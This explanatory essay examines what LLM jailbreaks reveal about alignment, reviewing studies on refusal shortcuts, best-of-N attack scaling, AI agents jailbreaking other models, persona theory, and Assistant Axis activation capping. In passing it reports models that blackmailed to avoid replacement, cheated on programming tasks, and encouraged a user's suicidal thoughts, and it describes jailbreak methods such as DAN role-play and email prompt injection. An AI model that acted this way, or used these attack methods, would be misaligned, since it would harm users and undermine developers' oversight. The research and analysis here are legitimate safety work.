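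The team also tracked these shortcuts during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In the first 40 steps, rewards rose quickly and the model depended more on the template. Over the next 60 or so, that dependence shrank but refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which suggests that the model was starting to rely on the sensitive words instead. By then it was earning nearly the maximum reward, so it had little more to gain by learning to judge what the user intended. Liu and colleagues reduced both problems by adding harmless requests with the same sensitive words and by training the model to give the same answer with and without the template.

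These two studies are good evidence that refusal training can produce a narrow substitute for the intended rule, and they show how. They are weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, because both teams used small models and much narrower training data than a large company would use. The substitute may also be less narrow than step 5 suggests. Most of the models that Pratap and colleagues tested resisted every single-message jailbreak, so what they had learned covered many kinds of disguised request. One commenter on Andréoletti's essay preferred to say that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, which makes the question one of degree.

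### Deceived models

Another commenter on the essay argued that a system can be easy to fool and still have good values, citing the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wipes out an alien planet because his commanders presented the attack to him as a simulation. If jailbreaks work by deception, they show that the model is gullible but reveal little about what it has learned to care about.

The reply in the discussion was that Ender acts on a false belief, and most jailbreaks don't create one. Translating a request into Zulu or encoding it in Base64 doesn't give the model false information. A better comparison would be a person who lets someone talk them into a murder, without threats or rewards, while fully aware that it is wrong, and most people would call that person unethical.

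This view explains disguises and nonsense strings well, but false justifications less well. A third commenter described a jailbreak in which a grieving user claims to already know a dangerous recipe because a relative used to recite it, and asks to hear it again for comfort. If the story were true, answering would add no danger and might be kind. On this reading, the model made a reasonable moral decision based on a lie. The commenter added that such a story appeals to morality, so it can only work on a model that has absorbed some.

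How much of the evidence this explains depends on how many jailbreaks really work by giving a reason. The participants in the discussion disagreed about that and had no figures. A jailbreak that reads like persuasion may not work by persuading. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning, for example, worked even when the reasons were absurd.

Even when a model does believe a lie, it may have good values and still not have learned the intended rule. A pharmacist who gives controlled drugs to anyone with a sad story may be kind but has not learned the job, because people who want the drugs for bad reasons will tell sad stories. Likewise, the rule that developers intend for nerve agents has to hold even when users lie. The objection therefore counts mainly against inferring bad values from jailbreaks.

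Models sometimes comply with harmful requests even when nobody has lied to them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied reasoning models after further training only on mathematics or programming. The models became more likely to answer harmful requests, and their written reasoning contained excuses that the user had not given. For example, after a request for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, the reasoning might include an unprompted assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences.

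The deceived-agent defence is hard to apply here because nobody deceived the models. But the finding also complicates step 3. After inventing an excuse, the models appeared to treat the request as less harmful, so they were not simply breaking a rule knowingly. The finding fits a model that has developed a stronger tendency to complete tasks and reasons its way towards completing them. The hardest question for this view is whether to describe that as a weak rule or a changed aim.

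### From a narrow rule to a rival goal

Even if step 5 is correct and models have learned a narrow rule for refusing, it doesn't follow that they have a goal that conflicts with their developers' aims. A night guard whose employer wants to keep thieves out might learn to stop anyone without a badge. A thief with a stolen badge would then get in. The guard has learned the wrong rule, but doesn't want the building robbed and wouldn't rob it given the chance.

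The conclusion that the model has a misaligned goal requires the further premise that the harmful answers come from an aim of the model's own, active across many situations. A jailbreak alone doesn't establish this premise, because the attacker asked for the harmful content. The narrow rule doesn't cover the request, so the model doesn't refuse and follows the instruction as it ordinarily would.

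The term "inner misalignment" in Andréoletti's title makes this step easy to miss. LessWrong's reference page *Inner Alignment* limits the problem to trained systems that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for ways to achieve an objective. Its example is humans, who use birth control even though evolution selected them for having offspring. By that standard, a model's failure to refuse in Zulu doesn't show inner misalignment, because it doesn't reveal an objective that the model is searching for ways to achieve. *Goal Misgeneralization* sets a lower standard, requiring only that the behaviour fit a goal. It explicitly does not require the model to represent the goal internally or "desire" it. Jailbreaks may meet that standard, but a "goal" in this sense is much less threatening than the word usually suggests.

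Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal way to decide when behaviour deserves the word. Let $\tau$ be a record of what a system does in a new environment. One can ask how probable that record would be if the system were pursuing some reward, averaging over the rewards it might be pursuing, and how probable it would be if the system were a "device" that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. In their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

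$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

The CoinRun agent's behavior provides plenty of evidence for such a test, since the agent steers around one obstacle after another and still ends up at the same wall. A jailbreak usually yields a single answer to a single request. A fixed policy of answering whatever doesn't resemble the refused training examples predicts that answer about as well as a goal of being informative does. Longer records could help distinguish the two explanations, especially if the model overcame obstacles to give harmful information or offered it without being asked.

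Andréoletti also draws support from theory, citing *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues that however well developers specify a goal, they cannot robustly give it to an AI system. The system always ends up with something slightly different, and strong optimisation can turn that difference into a serious failure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable the harder someone optimises for it. The paper therefore predicts that general-purpose AI agents will end up pursuing misaligned goals. If that is right, the theory supplies the missing premise. Jailbreaks themselves illustrate a gap between what developers intend and what a model learns, but they do not show that the model has learned a different goal.

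A more modest argument is that jailbreaks give reason for doubt about a model's goals, without showing what those goals are. Developers can test refusals directly, millions of times, and still haven't made them reliable. They have much less opportunity to test what a model would aim for in situations that have not yet arisen, so there is little reason for confidence that they have got those aims right.

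The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, argues roughly this from jailbreaks. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, which cites work from 2026, says that a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI system so far, often within hours of release. The memo lists this under the heading that a friendly persona is no evidence of underlying friendliness. Jailbreaks alone don't justify so strong a claim, because good behaviour towards ordinary users is at least some evidence about a model, even if an attacker can disrupt it. The memo also says that developers train AIs to "fake" the assistant persona, which assumes a different character underneath. Whether a jailbreak brings out another character is a separate dispute.

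Much of the rest of the memo is more directly relevant to goals. MIRI cites models that cheated on programming tasks, apologised, and then cheated again, and models that resorted to blackmail in test scenarios when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Nobody had asked for the bad behaviour in these cases, so instructions explain less of it than in a jailbreak.

### What the view predicts

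If a jailbroken model has learned the rule and breaks it anyway, it should still classify the request as harmful. Researchers can test this by asking the model to judge the request, or by reading its internal states, while the jailbreak is in place. If the jailbreak makes the model classify the request as harmless, step 3 would fail, and the case would be closer to that of the image classifier that labelled a panda as a gibbon.

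The view also predicts that after developers patch known failures, models will still fail on reworded versions. A patch adds examples to the training data, and a model can fit them by slightly widening its substitute rule without adopting the intended one. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents to find cheese in a maze. They first kept the cheese in the upper right corner. In other training runs, they placed it at random within a region around the corner, which they enlarged from run to run. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

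Patches can work well on the weakness they target, as training on varied grammar did. If developers trained a model against a few kinds of disguise and it then refused harmful requests in kinds it had not been trained on, that would count against the view. Persistent failure would support the view only moderately, because image classifiers have also stayed vulnerable through years of proposed defences, and their errors don't involve knowing a rule and breaking it. Harm recognition is a better test because the view and the comparison with adversarial images predict different results.

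## The view that a jailbreak is control by someone else

A jailbroken model does something its developer tried to prevent, but it usually does what the attacker wanted. In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, argued that jailbreaks are therefore no evidence that AI systems are uncontrollable. Suppose a developer trains a model never to insult people, and some users write prompts that get it to do so. The developer then trains the model to resist those prompts, and the users write more elaborate ones. At each stage, the most recent technique typically determines how the model behaves. Pope compared this to ping-pong, where nobody watching would conclude that the ball has an inner tendency to turn round.

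The argument is part of a larger one, that people can control AIs more easily than each other. A salesperson may get one chance with a customer, but a prompt writer can try many messages on a model that has no record of the earlier attempts. Pope also counts the threats, offers and emotional appeals that people use on each other as a kind of prompting, so if those are ways of controlling people, a jailbreak is a way of controlling a model.

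Pope and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, made the same point in their essay "AI is easy to control", describing jailbreaks as a method of control. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) disputed the essay's estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI is only about 1%.

### Misuse and misalignment

On this view, a jailbreak is a form of misuse, in which a person chooses the harm and uses the model as a tool to cause it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, distinguish harms by intent. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could produce bigoted text after an innocent opening such as "Two Muslims walked into a", so ordinary users might come across it by accident. They argue that training on human feedback has largely solved this problem and so made chatbots fit to sell. A jailbreak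 takes deliberate effort, and they think it silly to hold the developer responsible when a user tricks a chatbot into producing an insult.

Misuse doesn't always require a jailbreak. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing emails. Such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so to refuse all such requests a model would have to refuse to write emails. The code-fixing requests behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5 raise a similar difficulty, because both defenders and attackers want to know where code is weak. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said a demonstration of the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already publicly known.

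Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. A company can suspend the account of someone who misuses its model, but that doesn't change an aim the model pursues for every user. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues call it moot whether alignment training would protect people from a rogue AI. They expect well-resourced people to do harm with AI long before a rogue AI could, and such people can bypass the training. But a model with a misaligned goal can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, and training that a determined attacker could undo may still prevent that harm.

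### Alignment to the attacker's objective

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, give this view a mathematical form. Inference-time alignment means steering a model towards an objective while it is in use, without further training. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $q$ some text that the attacker adds to it. A second language model, the prompt writer $\rho$, produces $q$. The attacker looks for the prompt writer that achieves

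$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho(\cdot|x)}\big[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,q)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\rho_0(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The reward $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ rises with the probability that the target model gives the harmful answer. The KL term measures how far the prompt writer departs from an ordinary one, $\rho_0$, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the added text natural, which makes it harder for filters to detect. The objective has the same form as the one used to train InstructGPT, with a different reward.

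However, the developer's objective changes the chat model, while the attacker's changes only the prompt writer, so strictly speaking only the prompt writer becomes aligned with the attacker. The attacker's objective also resembles the attack on the panda picture, because both limit how far the input can change. The same kind of mathematics fits both control and adversarial examples, so it cannot show which of them a jailbreak is more like.

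### Best-of-N sampling

Finding prompts that the ideal prompt writer would favour can be computationally very hard. Beetham and colleagues therefore use best-of-N sampling. The attacker draws N additions from the ordinary prompt writer, tries them all and keeps the most successful. With GPT-2 as the prompt writer, the attacker could produce over 10,000 additions before GCG finished its first nonsense string.

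To see why repetition helps, suppose that each attempt at a harmful request has a one in 100 chance of getting a harmful answer, whatever happened on the other attempts. All N attempts fail with probability $0.99^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer}) = 1 - 0.99^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A model that looks safe when a tester tries each request once may therefore be easy for a patient attacker to break.

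The formula holds only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from the prompt, or from randomness in the model or its defences. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a prompt 100 times is no better than trying it once.

The chance of success also differs between requests. If one request in 100 always works and the others never do, the average chance is 1%, but 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only 1% of them, rather than the 63% expected if all were equally easy. Beetham and colleagues' results with Vicuna fall between these extremes. GPT-2's additions succeeded on 12.6% of requests with one attempt, 53.1% with ten and 97.1% with 100. If every request had been equally easy, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 74%. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the researchers judged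 success by looking for keywords near the start of each answer.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of this variation to predict the results of large attacks from small ones. In the model, the share of requests that remain unbroken after $N$ attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a clean power law. Repetition can also change which attack looks stronger. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken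 the other by the fifteenth.

The success of repetition is also hard to reconcile with the view that the model follows the latest instruction. Nguyen and colleagues repeated harmful requests without changing them, and a strict grader judged that half of the requests eventually got a harmful answer. In those cases the model already gave harmful answers some of the time, so the attacker got one by repeating the request rather than by steering the model toward new behavior.

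### What the bound establishes

Beetham and colleagues also prove a bound on how far best-of-N sampling falls short of the ideal prompt writer, $\rho^*$:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)}{N-1}.$$

If the KL term is finite, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as N grows. The researchers conclude that the attack approaches an optimal jailbreak as the attacker uses more computing power.

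The bound doesn't establish that enough attempts would break any model. The proof measures the gap by rank, the share of the ordinary prompt writer's additions that a given addition beats (technically, by the average logarithm of this share). The best of 100 random additions will on average beat about 99% of what the prompt writer produces. That holds however safe the target model is, so even the best addition may fail to break it.

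The bound shows that more sampling brings an attacker closer to the best prompt a particular prompt writer can produce, but not how likely that prompt is to work. If only one addition in a million works, the best of 100 will almost certainly fail despite its high rank. The bound also guarantees nothing if the ideal prompt is one that the ordinary prompt writer would never produce. Beetham and colleagues caution that their guarantees may not carry over to real conditions.

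### Whose control?

A car without a lock may steer perfectly, but its owner has little control over where it goes. Sam Marks made a similar objection to Pope and Belrose in a comment on Byrnes's post. He agreed that an attacker who jailbreaks a model has succeeded at aligning it. But he argued that the developer had failed, because the developer wanted a model that would never write racist text, whatever the input, and a little pressure was enough to make it write some.

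A defender of the essay replied that a person has to carry out the jailbreak, so the model is still under human control. This is a fair answer to the claim that jailbreaks show AI escaping human control altogether, but it doesn't answer Marks, whose point was about the developer's control. A model that obeys whoever spoke last will stop obeying the developer when someone else gives it conflicting instructions.

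Another critical reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, denied that people worried about human extinction use jailbreaks to argue that AI is uncontrollable. That was too sweeping, at least by 2026, when MIRI's memo cited jailbreaks as evidence that developers have limited control.

The claim that the latest technique wins is also only roughly true. Beetham and colleagues tested a defence that surrounds the attacker's text with a reminder to answer safely, so the attacker's text no longer comes last. With 100 attempts per request, the defence cut the attacks' success rate from 97% to 60% on the smaller of two Vicuna models and from 80% to 33% on the larger. Pope himself observed that each new OpenAI assistant had been more robust than the last. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher who attacks models to test them, also reports that some safeguards are improving, mainly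 through effort and investment. Attackers have responded with more sophisticated methods, but these take more work.

### When the attacker is another AI

The reply that a jailbreak needs a person to carry it out is weaker if an AI can do so. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models. Each attacker received a harmful request, opened with a neutral greeting and then had ten turns to plan and conduct the conversation without supervision. The attackers mostly used flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical situations.

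For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the maximum harm score. This gives the study's overall success rate of 97%, which is high partly because a single successful pairing was enough. Results varied widely between targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to 90% of the requests under at least one attacker, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only 3%, so the most recent speaker almost never got Claude to comply.

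A person still wrote the instructions for the attacking models, so defenders of the control view can say that this person controlled the target through another model. But the person's control over the attacking models was imperfect. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained harmful material and refused to continue, and one of the Qwen models sometimes misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

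The commenter who defended Pope and Belrose conceded that the attacker could also be an AI acting for itself. An agent might jailbreak another model to further its own goal, or a model in training might jailbreak the model that grades it to get a better score. The jailbroken model would still fit the control view, since it would be following someone else's instructions. But those instructions would come from an AI with a misaligned goal, so the view would no longer offer reassurance that humans remain in control.

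### Danger without a goal

A model that does whatever any user asks could be very dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment probably makes AI more dangerous overall, because it makes systems easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini discusses this argument in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* and is sceptical of it. *The AI Alignment Paradox* makes the related claim that the more virtuous an AI is, the more easily an adversary can make it vicious. These worries apply if alignment produces systems that obey everyone, but much less if it produces systems that reliably refuse to help with attacks.

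Narayanan and colleagues accept the danger but don't expect alignment training to remove it. A government can train its own model, and a criminal with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from a model whose parameters are public. Removing refusals has since become easier. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes a method called Heretic that strips out a model's safeguards with very little effort. The head of one AI security company told the newspaper that people could now do this from a phone. Narayanan and colleagues would therefore put the main defences elsewhere, such as in the social networks and software that attackers target. They still value alignment training as one of several obstacles to casual misuse.

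They make an exception for assistants with access to private data. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an assistant that reads it may follow them and hand over the recipient's data. The user has done nothing wrong. The attacker's intent makes this misuse, but for the user it is much like an accident, and the flaw is the assistant's readiness to obey whoever spoke last.

Byrnes argued that even an easy technical solution wouldn't prevent catastrophe, because people might not use it. Someone might deliberately build an AI with a strong goal, such as winning a war, and lose control of it. Belrose replied that decent people have mostly kept dangerous people in check for thousands of years, so good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue ones. Another participant cited the transatlantic slave trade as evidence that this record isn't good enough. Belrose also said that the 1%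 estimate left out misuse.

Pope's original essay was partly a warning that if AIs are easy to control, they will give more power to the governments and companies that control them, perhaps enough to make a society permanently more centralised. So on the control view, a compliant AI may still be dangerous, but the danger comes from the people directing it.

### When the prompt ends

If a jailbreak is only control by someone else, the model should do what the attacker asked and no more. For example, a model tricked into explaining how to pick a lock should not go on to suggest a burglary. If the attacker then asks for a soup recipe, the recipe should be harmless. In a new conversation without the jailbreak, the model should also refuse the original request about as often as before.

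Researchers have to remove the jailbreak from the conversation to test this properly. A chat model takes the earlier messages as input each time it answers, so if it keeps complying in the same conversation, the attacker's instructions may simply still be affecting it.

It can also be hard to tell how much an attacker asked for. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once it had obtained a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini went on to ask for more detail and practical applications. Both had been instructed to jailbreak the target, so Grok may have been following its instructions thoroughly or going beyond them. There would be clearer evidence against the control view if a model caused harm that no reading of the instructions called for, or if it kept behaving harmfully after the jailbreak was removed. Models that reason their way out of refusing are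 already a problem for this view, because they produce the justification themselves.

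## The view that a jailbreak calls up another character

Many role-play jailbreaks describe someone who would grant a request, rather than disguising the request or arguing for it. In the best-known early example, users told ChatGPT to speak as "DAN", an AI that could "Do Anything Now". On the control view, a model that complies is following an instruction to play a part. On another view, the part itself matters more, because a different persona, or character, answers in place of the assistant that the developer trained.

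### One model, many characters

A base model predicts the next words of novels, speeches and forum arguments, so it has to keep track of what each person in the text knows, wants and is likely to write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author with a huge number of characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly talk to that character. The Assistant still shows traces of the human characters. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar.

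A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* applied this idea to jailbreaks. The commenter argued that alignment compares what an agent wants with what people want, and that a language model is a source of many agents rather than a single one. Asking whether the model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, the DAN prompt leaves the Assistant as well aligned as before, but a different character answers. Long runs of sample answers and gradual escalation would have the same effect more slowly, as the character drifts.

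This doesn't imply that the new character is the model's true self, although a chatbot that suddenly turns abusive can give that impression. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that "it is role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters. The paper accepts that such episodes reveal something about the base model, which can produce disagreeable characters because it has learned from every kind of human writing.

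Marks and colleagues leave that question open. At one extreme, the model could be an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. At the other, it could be like an operating system, which runs characters but has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks in a way that serves an aim no character has, such as keeping users engaged. When trained models receive text that isn't a chat, they mostly continue it as a base model would and show no coherent goals, which is some evidence against the alien view. A jailbreak that calls up another character leaves nobody else to worry about if the operating-system view is right, but reveals little about the underlying creature if the alien view is right.

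### Prompts as evidence about who is speaking

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the idea a mathematical form. They write the model's probability distribution over text, before anyone has typed a prompt, as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one and α is the weight of the ill-behaved one. It is as if the model picked a character at the start, a bad one with probability α, and then wrote everything as that character. The text so far is evidence about which character it picked. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds are

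$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

So an attacker needs text that the bad character would write and the good one wouldn't.

Suppose that α is one in a million, and that the bad character is about 7.4 times as likely as the good one to write each sentence of the prompt. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad character by about 7.4, or roughly $e^2$, which is 2 nats of evidence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Overcoming odds of a million to one takes $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats, or about seven sentences.

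| Sentences in the prompt | Probability that the bad character is speaking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 9 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

For the first few sentences of the attacker's prompt, the model looks almost perfectly safe, and then its behavior changes quickly. Training that makes the bad character a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only about three and a half sentences.

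### What the theorem proves

The theorem itself doesn't require every sentence to carry the same amount of evidence. Wolf and colleagues give each sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

1. The model is a mixture of the kind above, with α greater than zero.
2. The bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first.
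3. Each new sentence from the bad component favours it over the good one by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

With α at one in a million, β at 2 and ε at 0.1, this comes to nine sentences.

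The theorem shows only that a prompt can make the model behave as badly as its bad component. If that component is merely rude, the prompt is guaranteed only to make the model rude. The commenter who defended the persona view first cited the theorem as proof that a prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper.

The theorem's assumptions are also stronger than they look. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem requires a part that stays bad forever. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of behaving well in each new sentence, however bad the preceding text. Its chance of writing 20 bad sentences in a row is about one in a million, and that chance halves with each further sentence. No fixed share of the model's probability can therefore belong to a character that always behaves badly, so the theorem doesn't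 apply to it.

With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common defences. If the developer puts well-behaved text before the user's prompt, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of that passage. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good character, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the developer generates $n$ answers and shows only the best, the attacker needs another $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, or just over two for 100 answers in the example above.

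The team tested the theory on a chat version of Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract the real components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express a bad trait, such as disagreeableness, and fed the copy's sentences to the original. They estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence, well above the 2 in the example, and α at between about one in 65 million and one in ten trillion. The fitted values implied that about three sentences would make the model disagreeable, close to the number it actually took. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. These experiments concern only attitudes, and a model that readily expresses a nasty opinion may still refuse to help with a weapon.

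### Whether an attacker can find the prompt

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that a prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Every encrypted file has a password that opens it, but the encryption is secure because finding the password would take too long. A language model could likewise be safe in practice if its worst prompts were hard enough to find.

Wolf and colleagues concede that real attackers cannot draw sentences from the bad component. But they prove, with one more assumption, that most samples from that component would work if they were long enough, so many different prompts would succeed. In their experiment, a fine-tuned copy of the model was a good enough substitute for the component. An attacker can make such a copy of an open model. With a closed model, the attacker has to guess what a bad character would write, which people who read novels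 can do fairly well. That may be why ordinary users found so many of the role-play jailbreaks.

The commenter who had cited the theorem accepted that making the shortest working prompt too long for the model's input, or too hard to find, would be a solution. But the commenter thought input limits were growing much faster than the minimum length of a jailbreak.

### The Assistant Axis

The mixture model leaves open whether real models represent characters this way. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined the activations, or internal states, of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, using five different instructions per role, and asked it 240 questions under each instruction. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model had actually taken on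 the role. The researchers averaged the activations during those answers to give each role a position. They located the default Assistant in the same way, and defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the Assistant.

A separate statistical analysis found that the largest difference among the roles lay in much the same direction. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other, with the default Assistant close to them. The base version of Gemma had almost the same arrangement of roles. When the team pushed base models along the axis, the models more often described their job as something like therapist or consultant. That fits the claim that post-training selects a character the model could already play. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a web page about the research, says that even the people who shape the Assistant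 don't fully know who it is.

The team then tested the models on 1,100 pairs of prompts, each combining a persona jailbreak with a harmful question, from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received the question alone. Pushing the models' internal state towards the Assistant greatly reduced the number of harmful answers. Usually the model still replied, but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses when playing an eco-extremist, but after the push it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

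A constant push can also disturb ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler method called activation capping. Let $h$ be the model's internal state at some layer, $v$ the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ a threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

If the state has fallen below τ along the axis, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves the state unchanged. The team set τ at roughly the Assistant's usual position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

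Capping changes only the internal state and leaves the prompt alone, so this result is good evidence that the shift away from the Assistant causes some of the harm. The shift doesn't explain all of the harm, because a 60% reduction still leaves more than a quarter of the jailbreaks working. The reduction may be smaller on new jailbreaks, since the researchers chose the settings partly because they worked well on this collection.

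Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to a capped model unless capping makes one of the theorem's assumptions false, for instance by ensuring that no character can stay bad indefinitely. The commenter hoped that the theorem might not apply to such a method, because a capped model is more than a plain language model, but a capped model still assigns probabilities to text, and the theorem is about those probabilities.

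### Drift without an attacker

Models also left the Assistant's usual position when nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case study, Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When the team replayed the conversations with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama recognised the distress.

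The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The latest message thus seems to matter more than the model's previous position. This fits the mixture model only loosely, because in that model every sentence adds to a running total, and early sentences count as much as late ones. However, what a user writes also depends on the conversation so far, so the effect of the latest message is hard to separate from that of earlier ones.

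A model can also return to the Assistant character. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice from a position far from the Assistant. They then asked it to explain ordinary things, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several of these requests, Qwen was back in the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful request about half the time, even though the jailbreak was still in the conversation. If Qwen were simply obeying the attacker's instructions, it would not be obvious why harmless questions weakened their effect.

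The axis shows how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which character it has adopted, so distance alone doesn't determine how the model will behave. The team combined the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions and followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. Qwen gave harmful answers more often the further it was from the Assistant after the opening, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

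None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. The users in the drift experiments were simulated. The researchers also doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

### How far the Assistant disappears

If a jailbreak calls up another character, that character may have replaced the Assistant, or the Assistant may be playing it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared a small Gemma model acting as the default Assistant, playing a role such as a janitor or a dog, and writing a story. They broke the model's internal states down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable property of the text. At the middle of the three layers they examined, role-play shared 44 features with the Assistant, while story writing shared only seven. The roles kept a core of Assistant features and added their own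 style and subject matter, but the characters in stories lacked that core.

The study used only harmless characters, so it cannot show which Assistant features survive when the role is a criminal. If its findings hold for villains too, a role-play jailbreak doesn't remove the Assistant altogether, and the commenter's picture of an innocent, silent Assistant is too simple. A jailbreak that asks for a story might then be fundamentally different from one that assigns a role.

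Researchers can also train two characters into one model and attack one of them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained a second, honest persona to review the main persona's answers. In 30 jailbreak attempts aimed only at the main persona, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. One model can therefore give a harmful answer as one persona and condemn it as the other. But a jailbreak can also work on a well-aligned character instead of bypassing it. When an automated attacker targeted the honest persona directly, it succeeded after four attempts on average.

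A harmful character can also stay hidden. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 good answers without it. The malicious character appeared with the trigger and almost vanished without it, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. But the researchers had trained this character into the models deliberately, so the experiment shows that a prompt can call up a dormant malicious character, not that normal safety training leaves one behind.

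### The alignment paradox

Training that makes the Assistant's good character more distinct may also make the opposite character easier to specify. West and Aydin argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, so alignment training teaches a model to distinguish the two more clearly. Once the model represents that difference separately from everything else, an adversary may be able to reverse it without affecting the model's other abilities.

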